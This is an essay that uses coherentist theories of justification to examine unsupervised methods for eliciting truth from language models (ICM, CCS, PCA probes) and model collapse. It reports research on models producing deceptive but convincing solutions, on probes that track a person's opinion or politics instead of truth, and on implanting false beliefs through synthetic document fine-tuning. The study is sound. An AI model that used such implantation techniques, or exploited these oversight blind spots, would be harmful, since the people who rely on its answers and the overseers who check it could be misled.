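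Schlick also thought the coherence theory had seemed plausible because its defenders were considering only statements that actually occur in science, which already derive from observation. Among such statements, agreement is a good sign of truth. A defender might suggest keeping whichever statements require the fewest changes elsewhere. Schlick replied that one must first decide which statements to consider, and that nobody can exclude jokes and lies without asking where a statement came from.

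Schlick then imagined that all his books and teachers agreed perfectly with one another but contradicted much of what he saw for himself. By Neurath's standard, he would have to give up his own observations because the other statements outnumbered them. Schlick said he would never do so: "What I see, I see!"

Schlick held that knowledge makes contact with reality in statements such as "Here now blue", which are certain at the moment of observation. Once written down with a name and a date, such a statement becomes a hypothesis like any other, because memory and printing can fail. These statements therefore can't serve as a foundation for further knowledge, but they can end an inquiry, as when an astronomer predicts a point of light at the cross wires, looks, and sees it. Neurath dismissed this as metaphysics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, and Rudolf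 Carnap asked how such statements could be translated into the language of physics. Schlick answered that they can be translated, and that they lend the translation some support but not their certainty. The isolation objection requires only that some statements owe part of their credibility to the way the world affected the speaker, not that any are infallible, which seems a lot to claim.

### Letting observation into the system

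BonJour tried to meet the objection in 1985 without giving up coherentism. He called a belief cognitively spontaneous if it comes to someone without inference, as when she glances at a desk and believes that there is a red book on it. She can still justify this belief from within her system, because she also believes that spontaneous beliefs of this kind are usually true. BonJour's Observation Requirement says that any justified system must contain spontaneous beliefs that are likely to be true by the system's own standards.

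BonJour then argued that new spontaneous beliefs keep arriving and can easily disrupt a system, so if it stays coherent and stable in the long run, something must explain this. He thought the best explanation was that the system roughly matches the world. The longer the run and the greater the coherence, the more likely the match. Hauptli objects that the argument needs real input, while the requirement may secure only the appearance of input.

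In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) poses a dilemma about this requirement. It may mean only that people must believe that some of their beliefs come from experience. A coherentist can accept that, but Schlick's storyteller can meet it too, by including a narrator who believes he saw the events. Or the requirement may mean that some beliefs must really come from experience. This guarantees input from experience, but justification then no longer depends only on relations among beliefs, so the theory is no longer coherentist.

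BonJour accepted the objection. In his book he had replied that people must believe and use a system, and that someone who tried to live by an invented one would soon find that the spontaneous beliefs it predicted did not occur. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) concedes that this reply depends on a person's direct awareness of her own beliefs and when they occur, which a coherentist is not entitled to assume. He gave up pure coherentism, though he still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist part.

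Nicholas Rescher's 1973 method uses experience from the start. It begins with truth-candidates, which are claims that already have something in their favor. Suppose one thermometer reads 24 degrees, another reads 10, and a neighbor says it is over 20. Rescher would find every consistent set to which no other candidate can be added without contradiction. Here, one set contains the first thermometer's reading and the neighbor's claim, and the other contains only the second thermometer's reading. He would then choose the more plausible set. The fairy tale is excluded because its claims have nothing in their favor. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no obvious relation between Rescher's plausibility and coherence as philosophers usually understand it, so coherence in that sense contributes little to the result.

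Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence uses a network of propositions. Positive links join hypotheses to what they explain, negative links join rivals, and scores spread along the links until they settle. Under his principle of data priority, each observation proposition also gets a small score of its own through a link to a special unit with a fixed score. Without that unit, two rival stories with the same pattern of links would end with equal scores. Thagard denies that this is foundationalism, because we can still reject an observation if it fits poorly with the rest of the network. However, weak foundationalists also allow us to reject basic beliefs because of other beliefs.

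Haack compares justification to solving a crossword. The clues stand for experience and the crossing entries for a person's other beliefs. How justified a belief is depends on how well the evidence supports it, how secure the supporting beliefs are independently of that belief, and how much of the relevant evidence the person has. Haack thinks no belief is basic. For example, how justified a person is in believing there is a dog in the room depends on both how things look to her and what she believes about dogs. Haack argues that weak foundationalists ignore those other beliefs when they assign the belief its initial credibility, then use them to raise that credibility.

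BonJour doubted that Haack could explain how an experience, which is not a sentence, supports a sentence. Haack answers that the evidence for someone's belief about a rabbit can include the fact that they are in the state a normal observer would be in when looking at a rabbit in good light, even if they have no belief about that state. This assumes that people normally perceive the things around them. Haack accepts that if an evil demon produced all our experiences, our standards of justification would no longer indicate truth, just as wrong clues can lead to a completed crossword in which every entry fits but many are wrong.

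Donald Davidson agreed with coherentists that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, but he thought that beliefs are mostly true by their nature. In simple cases, what a belief is about depends on what usually causes it. If someone says "rabbit" mostly when rabbits are around, an interpreter should take the word to mean rabbit. An interpreter who concluded that most of a speaker's simple beliefs were false would have good reason to suspect a bad translation. Critics often object with the case of someone whose brain a scientist removed last night and connected to a computer that feeds it false experiences. The brain's concepts come from an ordinary life, so its beliefs about where it is now are coherent but false. Davidson's argument also implies that we can presume beliefs are true before considering how well they cohere.

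Critics class most of these theories as weak foundationalism because the theories face the same dilemma. If the favored beliefs have some credibility apart from coherence, coherence only adds to it, which is what weak foundationalists say. C. I. Lewis required such independent credibility of witnesses. If the favored beliefs have none, the fairy tale is as well justified as the textbook. Haack has some grounds for refusing the label, since she recognizes no basic beliefs, but she too relies on experience to supply what coherence cannot.

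### The pretrained prior as a source of facts

Qiu and colleagues consider the same objection, with conspiracy theories in place of fairy tales. They reply that the pretrained prior keeps coherence training from being isolated. A set of answers that contradicts the pretraining text will usually be improbable under this prior and so get a low score. Much of that text comes from people who had observed what they describe, so the reply is close to Schlick's explanation of why agreement among scientific statements is a good sign.

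The rules of probability show how the text enters the score. Let T be the pretraining text and A a set of answers:

log p(T) + log p(A | T) = log p(A) + log p(T | A)

Both sides are the log probability of the text and answers together, calculated in different orders. Since T is fixed, the most probable answers after pretraining are those that best combine being probable beforehand with making the text probable. A search for coherent answers is therefore also a search for answers that fit the text. The equation holds only approximately for language models.

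#### A guarantee that depends on the prior

Qiu and colleagues' Proposition 5.4 connects the quality of the prior to accuracy. Suppose that a developer has ground-truth labels for N randomly chosen questions. Let χ(π) be the coherence of a labeling π, the logarithm of its joint probability under the prior. The developer picks the labeling with the highest value of

accuracy on the N checked questions − √[(−2χ(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

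Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The term after the minus sign penalizes labelings that the prior finds improbable. With probability 1 − δ, the chosen labeling then satisfies

accuracy on all questions ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ(π*) + log₂ e

and π* is the true labeling, which takes −χ(π*) bits to write down. The better the prior predicts the truth, the smaller G is and the stronger the guarantee.

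The penalty is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every labeling's accuracy on the whole set differs from its accuracy on the checked questions by at most its penalty. The true labeling gets every checked question right, so its score is 1 minus its penalty. The chosen labeling scores at least as high, so its accuracy on the whole set is at least 1 minus the true labeling's penalty. This argument gives a somewhat better bound than the published one, which subtracts twice the penalty.

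Both bounds are loose, as shown by an example with 1,000 true-or-false questions, 500 random checks and a δ of 5 percent. If the prior gives each true answer a probability of 0.99, encoding the true answers takes 14.5 bits and the published bound guarantees 63 percent accuracy. If that probability is 0.9, encoding them takes 152 bits and the published bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The better bound guarantees 81 percent in the first case and 44 percent in the second. Yet in both cases, a model that chose the more probable answer to each question would get all of them right.

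The guarantee also requires ground-truth labels, so it doesn't hold when N is zero. ICM uses no such labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that training can work without them because the pretraining text serves the same function as the checked questions, as the equation above suggests, provided that the developer chooses a suitable number of new questions. They support this with a heuristic argument but don't claim to prove it.

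#### Choosing between priors

Their Theorem 5.5 concerns which prior to use. Let P be the prior and Q another probability distribution over labelings. KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits needed to write down a labeling drawn from Q when the code is based on P instead of Q. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen labeling is at least

(terms that do not depend on the prior) − √[(2 + o(1)) / (N log₂(1/δ))] · KL(Q‖P)

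where o(1) stands for something that shrinks toward zero as δ does. Suppose Q is the distribution that the real answers come from. The guarantee is then strongest for the prior closest to that distribution. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available, because it has learned from the largest and most representative sample.

The theorem assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits in a labeling, so it covers only extremely unlucky cases. If "much larger" means ten times, then in the example where the truth takes 152 bits, one term that does not depend on the prior is −√(3,040/N). The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless the developer makes more than 3,040 random checks, though the set has only 1,000 questions.

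Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem establishes little. It identifies the prior that maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Subtracting something from a valid lower bound leaves another valid bound, for which some method could also be called optimal, so this optimality means little unless the bound is tight. A method that is best in the worst case can still do worse than others on typical problems, and they ran no direct comparison with other ways of penalizing complicated labelings. The theorem gives some reason to use a pretrained prior but little reason to expect the resulting answers to be true.

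#### Base, chat and reasoning models as priors

Qiu and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing three kinds of Qwen3 model as priors: base models, with only pretraining; chat models, with further training on human feedback; and reasoning models, with further training on problems whose answers a program can check. They collected eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions and measured how coherent each chatbot's answers were under each prior. They compared the results with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better.

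Small priors of all three kinds performed about equally well. As the priors grew, base models showed the best trend in how closely coherence matched the ratings, followed by reasoning models and then chat models. Qiu and colleagues infer that training on human preferences weakens the connection between coherence and accuracy, and that training on checkable problems partly restores it.

This is weak evidence. The ratings measure what voters like, and Qiu and colleagues use them as a stand-in for truthfulness. With only eight chatbots, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Still, if the ratings reflected only taste, one would expect the chat models to predict them best, since those models had learned from people's preferences.

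Another of their experiments bears more directly on the fairy tale. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored the solutions in groups of about five related problems. The model assigned the deceptive solutions a higher probability than the honest ones when each was taken alone. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more, so a score based on this mutual support favored them.

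Qiu and colleagues suggest that a liar who had to be plausible across many related questions would in effect have to tell the truth. The experiment doesn't test this. Schlick's storyteller would have made the solutions support one another, but GPT-5 was told only to make them convincing.

### Books, teachers and nothing else

A pretrained model is in the position Schlick imagined, except that it has only the books and teachers, with no observations of its own to compare with them. Much of its training text derives from observation, so its answers are not a fairy tale. But the text also contains mistakes that many writers share, and the model may assign those mistakes a higher probability than the truth.

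Qiu and colleagues accept that the prior must be fairly truthful. They require the true labeling to take fewer bits than the average labeling drawn at random from the prior. Otherwise, they say, the search may settle on coherent falsehoods. Even when the condition holds, shared mistakes can survive. Suppose a model answers 1,000 unrelated true-or-false questions, each with 90 percent confidence, and is right about 950 and wrong about 50 common misconceptions. The true labeling takes about 311 bits, while labelings drawn from the prior average 469. The prior therefore meets the condition, but its most probable labeling still contains all 50 misconceptions.

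Questions are rarely so unrelated, so coherence may help. The belief that people use only 10 percent of their brains conflicts with much that medical writers say about brain injuries. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and drop the belief, as Qiu and colleagues hope. But a wrong date that one historian copied from another may conflict with nothing in the text, in which case searching for coherence gives the model no reason to correct it.

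BonJour's long-run argument does not apply either, because it requires input that keeps arriving. A model's training text stops at some date. If an official left office a month later, the model may still name that person, and its answers about the official's duties, deputies and plans may all agree, much like the beliefs of the brain connected to the computer. Another hundred rounds of resampling would not make these answers more credible. Stability is evidence of truth only when something could have disturbed it, and self-training introduces no new facts that could do so. This fits with the finding that self-training does not gain from larger datasets. Qiu and colleagues' own historical example also depends on new input. They say that defenses of slavery came to look incoherent when confronted with "new, incoming observations", such as the idea of universal human rights.

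### Training on the output of earlier models

Contact with the world can also weaken from one model to the next. When Qiu and colleagues describe training with their method, they start each round from the original model. They say that continuing from the previous round's model usually leads to model collapse, in which a model gets worse as it trains on its own output or that of earlier models.

The simplest case of collapse uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the loop: fit a model to real data, generate new data from it, fit the next model to those, and repeat. Suppose that the real data have variance σ² and that each generation fits a new curve to 100 samples, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. The mean of a sample is always at least as close to the sample, in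 this sense, as the true mean is. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/100. The next generation starts from the smaller variance, so

expected variance after g generations = σ² · (1 − 1/100)^g

The variance shrinks by an average of 1 percent a generation, so after 100 generations about 37 percent remains on average. A typical run keeps only about 13 percent, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow raise the average. The center also drifts by roughly 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The final curve is usually too narrow and in the wrong place, even though each generation fitted its own data well.

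Favoring probable answers speeds this up. Gibbs sampling from a bell curve with β = 1.1 divides the variance by 1.1. Combined with the 1 percent loss from refitting, this leaves 90 percent of the variance after one generation and about 35 percent after ten.

In July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported collapse in several kinds of model, including OPT, a small language model from Meta. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes two stages in their results. First, errors build up and the model drifts from the true distribution, and then rare events disappear for good. In one example, a model continued a passage about medieval church building, and by the ninth generation it was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors. These were indiscriminate loops, in which nobody selected the good output or supplied enough new human text.

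*Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes the main reply, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that collapse can be avoided if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. The same holds for the bell curve, where one can calculate the effect of keeping some real data:

| What each generation trains on | Expected variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the previous model | 37% |
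| 90 samples from the previous model and 10 new real ones | 95% |
| All earlier samples, including the first 100 real ones, and 100 new ones from the latest model | 98% |

In the last row, real samples make up only 1 percent of the data by the end, but they prevent most of the loss because every generation uses them.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which the error levels off when data accumulate. It also cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse and a proof that collapse can persist in a mixture of real and synthetic data. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as collapse. A model can stop getting worse but remain worse than one trained on real data alone, as in the last two rows of the table.

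*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error in real models: too few samples, a model that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. The bell curve example includes only the first. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a kind of model often used to generate images, retraining it each round on a mixture of fresh and synthetic data. With too little fresh data, a simple test distribution gradually spread out instead of narrowing. Developers therefore can't assume that ten percent real data is always enough, and those who watch only for shrinking variety could miss the problem.

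ICM, run once from a pretrained model, avoids this loop, but a developer who used the resulting model to label data for the next one would enter it. Pretraining text is changing too. *Technohybridism* points out that people keep and publish some of what models write, and later models train on it. Human selection may remove some errors, but later models will get more of their text from earlier models and less from people who have observed the world themselves.

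Outside checks can replace some real data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* studies models trained repeatedly on programs they have written, with a filter that decides which programs to keep. Filters that compile or run the programs gave results that agreed with whether the programs were correct, while the model's own review did not. The result of compiling or running a program depends on the program itself, regardless of how the model judges it. But a program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so relying on the compiler alone will let some bad programs through.

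## The alternative systems objection and labelings that fit equally well

A belief system can be in contact with the facts and still have rivals that fit those facts equally well, and the alternative systems objection is about these rivals. Its best-known example comes from Bertrand Russell, who used it in 1907 against the coherence theory of truth. William Stubbs, a historian and Bishop of Oxford, had died of natural causes in 1901. Russell pointed out that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" also coheres with some set of propositions. That set could describe a victim, a trial, and a church that printed false obituaries to hide the scandal.

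Against coherentism as a theory of justification, the argument runs as follows:

1. For any coherent belief system, some other system is incompatible with it and just as coherent.
2. If coherence alone justifies beliefs, equally coherent systems are equally justified.
3. Incompatible systems cannot both be true, so someone with no better reason for one than for the other is not justified in accepting either.
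4. Therefore, if coherence alone justifies beliefs, nobody is justified in accepting any coherent system.

Most people think that some beliefs are justified, so the critic concludes that coherence alone is not enough.

A system may have plenty of contact with the facts, unlike Schlick's fairy tale, and still fit them no better than a rival does. A detective may have fingerprints, a time of death and a motive, and find that either of two suspects' guilt would explain all of it. The evidence rules out thousands of other stories, but requiring the story to fit the evidence doesn't help the detective decide between these two, because both already fit.

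Coherentists can question the first premise. Anyone who accepts the hanging story has to explain away obituaries, church records and the memories of people who knew Stubbs, and by BonJour's standards each of these makes the story less coherent. Perfect ties may be rare among systems that have to accommodate a lot of experience. But BonJour never said how to weigh his conditions against one another, so it is hard to show that a rival scores lower. Coherentists can also question the third premise, since two people with different experiences may both be justified in beliefs that conflict. That reply is little use to a developer who wants correct labels, because two labelings that disagree can't both be correct. With a training method, however, one can check the first premise directly by writing down the score and counting the labelings that reach its best value.

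### A loss that is the same for true and false

The labelings that fit equally well are easy to count for one early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, which searches a model's activations for a direction that assigns opposite, confident labels to a statement and its negation. The goal was to find out what a model represents as true even when its output is false. The models tested, such as T5 and GPT-J, are now very old, but the later arguments about self-training start from this method.

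As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. CCS uses them as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for each text.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the last word.
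4. Train a probe, a small classifier that gives each number in the activations a weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability that the text is true.

The model itself does not change. The probe learns by minimizing a loss, which for one question is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

where p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ is the probability that the "No" text is true. The first term is for consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would be satisfied by a probe that answered 0.5 to everything. The second term is for confidence, and pushes the smaller probability toward zero.

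Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9 instead, the loss is still 0.05, because neither term depends on which probability belongs to which text. Swapping the probabilities for every question turns the labeling into its negation without changing the loss. A probe that separates true from false perfectly may therefore label true answers false and false answers true.

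Burns and colleagues handled this in their evaluations by reporting whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions. This requires ground-truth labels, though only enough to settle one yes-or-no choice. They also described a method that in principle needs no labels. If "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must also be false, and whichever side it falls on is the false side. This should work if the model represents compound sentences along the same direction as simple ones. It would not help if the probe had picked up something other than truth, such as the opinions of a person who thinks cats are reptiles, because that person also rejects the compound sentence.

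Burns and colleagues reported that CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrong answers in the prompt, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when asked directly, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80. But a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have had little to do with the falsehoods. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that CCS finds a model's knowledge rather than its likely output.

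Burns and colleagues also took the difference between each pair of activations and sorted the questions along the direction in which these differences vary most. That technique, principal component analysis (PCA), has no term for consistency, yet it reached 70.1 percent accuracy. Most of the accuracy must have come from the pairs of texts and from truth being prominent in these datasets.

### Two to the power of n perfect labelings

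Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that negation is only one of the rivals. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question contains an odd number of letters. Write h for the feature, with h = 1 if a question has it and h = 0 if it does not. Now let the probe give the "Yes" text the probability h and the "No" text the probability 1 − h. Then

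consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence term = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The total loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible, even though the probe's verdicts depend only on whether the number of letters is odd. The same proof works for any yes-or-no feature. Every way of answering n questions is such a feature, so all 2ⁿ labelings achieve zero loss. Ten questions have 1,024 possible labelings, only one of which is correct.

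Their second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Take any probe and any labeling, and wherever the two disagree, replace both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus themselves. The 0.9 and 0.2 from before become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum was 0.1 too high and is now 0.1 too low, so the consistency term is unchanged. For the confidence term, Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that measures how close the nearest probability is to either 0 or 1. The answer is 0.1 both times. The new probe gives the chosen labeling and has exactly the same loss as the old one. (The original confidence term rewards only probabilities near 0. A probe that had to give the same answer to everything would do best with 0.4, for no good reason.)

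This is a very strong form of the first premise of the alternative systems objection, but it concerns which labelings the loss permits, not which one training finds. A real probe outputs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it can only approach a loss of zero. A linear probe also can't produce every labeling. After step 3, the average total over the "Yes" texts equals the average over the "No" texts, so no linear probe can call every "Yes" true and every "No" false. A probe with thousands of weights can still fit a great many arbitrary labelings of a few hundred questions. The labeling it learns depends on how strongly the model represents each feature, the wording of the prompt and the random start, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect that labeling to match the truth.

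The theorem does not apply to ICM, because ICM's score includes the model's own probabilities and two consistent labelings will rarely tie. But the wrong labeling could score higher, which would be worse than a tie. ICM failed to learn a preference for poems about the sun, which showed that a more salient idea can displace the intended one.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the probes find in practice. In the main experiments, the language model Chinchilla processed movie reviews, and CCS and PCA had to sort the reviews into positive and negative without labels. Both did well. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. PCA sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

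No real dataset looks like that, so the next experiment used a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews and added that "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers". After each review, the prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods without labels predicted Alice's stated opinion accurately and no longer predicted whether the review was positive. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The methods without labels found a different system even though they had this contact with the facts.

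One might object that the prompt more or less asked for this, since a good predictor of text should expect the next speaker to copy Alice if everyone else does. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than Alice's opinion. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, gave an equally clear result only when the prompt restated Alice's view several times.

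A subtler version avoids the matching words and includes no opinion from Alice on the text in question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA mostly gave the correct topic, so the effect is less general than the one with stated opinions.

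Collin Burns had suggested that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so one could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and that each of those sets of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would exclude the "Banana" feature but not the beliefs of a reasonably logical person who is wrong. I think this is their best argument, but it is a prediction about future methods that their experiments don't establish.

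### Harder tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked whether newer methods cope better, and with less artificial data. Each of their datasets lacks one of the advantages that ICM's original tasks had:

| Challenge | Data | Task |
|---|---|---|
| A salient feature other than truth | Pairs of GSM8K solutions with an added cue | Pick the correct solution |
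| A salient feature other than truth | LIAR: political statements from the website PolitiFact | Judge whether a statement is factually correct |
| A salient feature other than truth | Civil Comments: comments from a news site | Detect one property, such as sexual explicitness, when another, such as toxicity, is also present |
| Imbalance | GSM8K solutions, from 0 to 100 percent correct | Rank correct solutions above incorrect ones |
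| Imbalance | Ctrl-Z: sequences of computer commands, 50, 99 or 100 percent safe | Rank safe sequences above malicious ones |
| No definite answer | GSM8K solutions mixed with political opinions | Be confident about the mathematics and not about the opinions |

The percentages describe the training data. All the models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, either the 8B or the 70B.

Two of the methods without labels were probes, CCS and PCA. A third was bootstrapping, used in place of ICM, which takes more compute. Canavan and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on labeled examples of an easy task in the hope that it will work on a hard one. The easy task was judging which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, they included direct questions, random probes, and methods with access to correct labels.

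#### Sorting by the wrong feature

In the mathematics task, the strongest cue was a sentence saying that a professor had given a certain answer. The professor agreed with one of the two solutions at random, so was right half the time. This cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation points and question marks usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor cue lowers accuracy most because agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation. Another possible reason is that professors are usually right about school mathematics, so the cue would be good evidence in ordinary text.

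LIAR offers a cleaner case of rival systems because each statement has two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Every method sorted the statements mainly by politics when the prompt was about whether they were left-wing. When the prompt was about factual correctness, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels better than the factual ones. An 8B model may not contain enough information to determine whether many of these statements are true, which would leave politics as the easiest basis for sorting them. The methods would then be less at fault, but a developer would still get political labels presented as factual ones.

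The news comments gave a similar result. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched explicitness.

#### Lopsided data

Canavan and colleagues measured performance on the ranking tasks by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

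A lopsided training set should be bad for CCS. If every solution in it is correct, then in the right labeling every "Yes" is true and every "No" is false, and subtracting the averages rules that labeling out. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. The same reasoning applies with the labels reversed when all the solutions are incorrect, but in that case both methods did as well as usual or better. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

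The command sequences matter more for safety, since someone looking for malicious behavior will mostly have harmless examples. With 99 or 100 percent safe training data, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use that data. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. A method could also score well on this dataset by recognizing a weaker model's style, because that model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

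#### Confidence about opinions

In the last task, a good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to opinions such as how the law should treat gun ownership. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

where G is the set of scores for GSM8K, P is the set for the political opinions, Var is the variance and μ is the average. If the mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 2, the political scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the averages are equal, relative confidence is 80 percent. If both standard deviations are 2, it is 50 percent. Some methods ranked the mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60 percent. Their confidence in political opinions was therefore comparable to their confidence in arithmetic.

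The measure has a weakness, because it also falls when the two averages are far apart. If both standard deviations are 2 and the averages differ by 4, it is only 25 percent. CCS had partly sorted the items by dataset, so its low score reflects that mistake as well as overconfidence. Bootstrapping is a clearer example of overconfidence, since it ranked the mathematics items well but still gave extreme scores to opinions.

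#### Two partial remedies

The first remedy was to combine many probes in the hope that some would track truth. An ensemble used 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, weighted either by how much they agreed or by how well they did on the easy labeled task. The second was to train a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, so that the labels might rule out features unrelated to truth. Both remedies sometimes helped, and the PCA ensembles were less prone to track politics in LIAR, but neither was reliable across the challenges.

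Canavan and colleagues also tried a method designed to fix this problem, proposed by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. The method groups the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster. Prompts that end in "Banana" should then form one cluster, and the subtraction should remove what they have in common. The method made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

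Better results may still be possible, because the study covers no method that fine-tunes the model, and its mix of school mathematics and political opinions is not very realistic. But it gives no evidence that the newer methods avoid the problem Farquhar and colleagues found.

### Why a wrong labeling can go unnoticed

A developer would use these methods mainly where nobody can supply correct labels, which means nobody can measure accuracy either. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The developer could test the method on GSM8K first and get an excellent result, then apply it to legal questions where some other feature is more salient than truth. The developer could not detect the problem from the training score, since labels based on political leaning can be as consistent and confident as labels based on fact.

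Repeating the run catches only some of these failures. In the "Banana" experiment, different random starts led to different labelings, so comparing the runs would reveal a problem. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the runs agreed with one another but were all wrong. Comparing different methods has the same limitation, because CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Reading a sample of the labels would help with movie reviews, but only because people can judge the reviews themselves.

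### Implanting a false belief

In all these experiments the correct answers were still somewhere in the model. Other studies build the false system directly, using synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and a second model trains on them. This resembles the case of the church that printed false obituaries for Bishop Stubbs, except that these documents really exist.

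Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such beliefs hold. For each false claim, they started from a description several paragraphs long that gave the claim a background, supporting reasons and consequences. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents based on the description, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350.

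The models applied most of these claims in tasks far removed from the documents. A model with the baking belief used it when writing software for an oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models mostly kept such beliefs when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. When a second model pointed out contradictions in a debate, they often defended the beliefs with details from the invented background. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference, and one model mentioned that 350 degrees is common advice but still chose 450.

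Training implanted the obvious falsehoods less robustly. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. The model therefore treated gravity in two incompatible ways, depending on the question.

Slocum and colleagues also examined activations using truth probes trained on general knowledge, which usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they searched for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way. They found one for most of the claims, but not for any claim about events after the model's training data ended, or for three of the five about earlier events. By this measure, the most plausible falsehoods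 were indistinguishable from knowledge. The others may have been distinguishable because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, rather than because the model disbelieved the claims.

#### Whether this is a rival system

In these results, false beliefs support one another, affect related judgments and survive criticism. When the false claim is plausible, these beliefs come close to what coherentists mean by a rival system, though one that covers only a single topic. How far the system extends seems to depend on the model. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests related beliefs, for instance whether a model that has learned of a new planet discovered in 2025 also expects new astronomy textbooks. It reports that a 3B model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. An 8B model left unrelated beliefs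 alone more reliably, but did not always adjust the related ones much.

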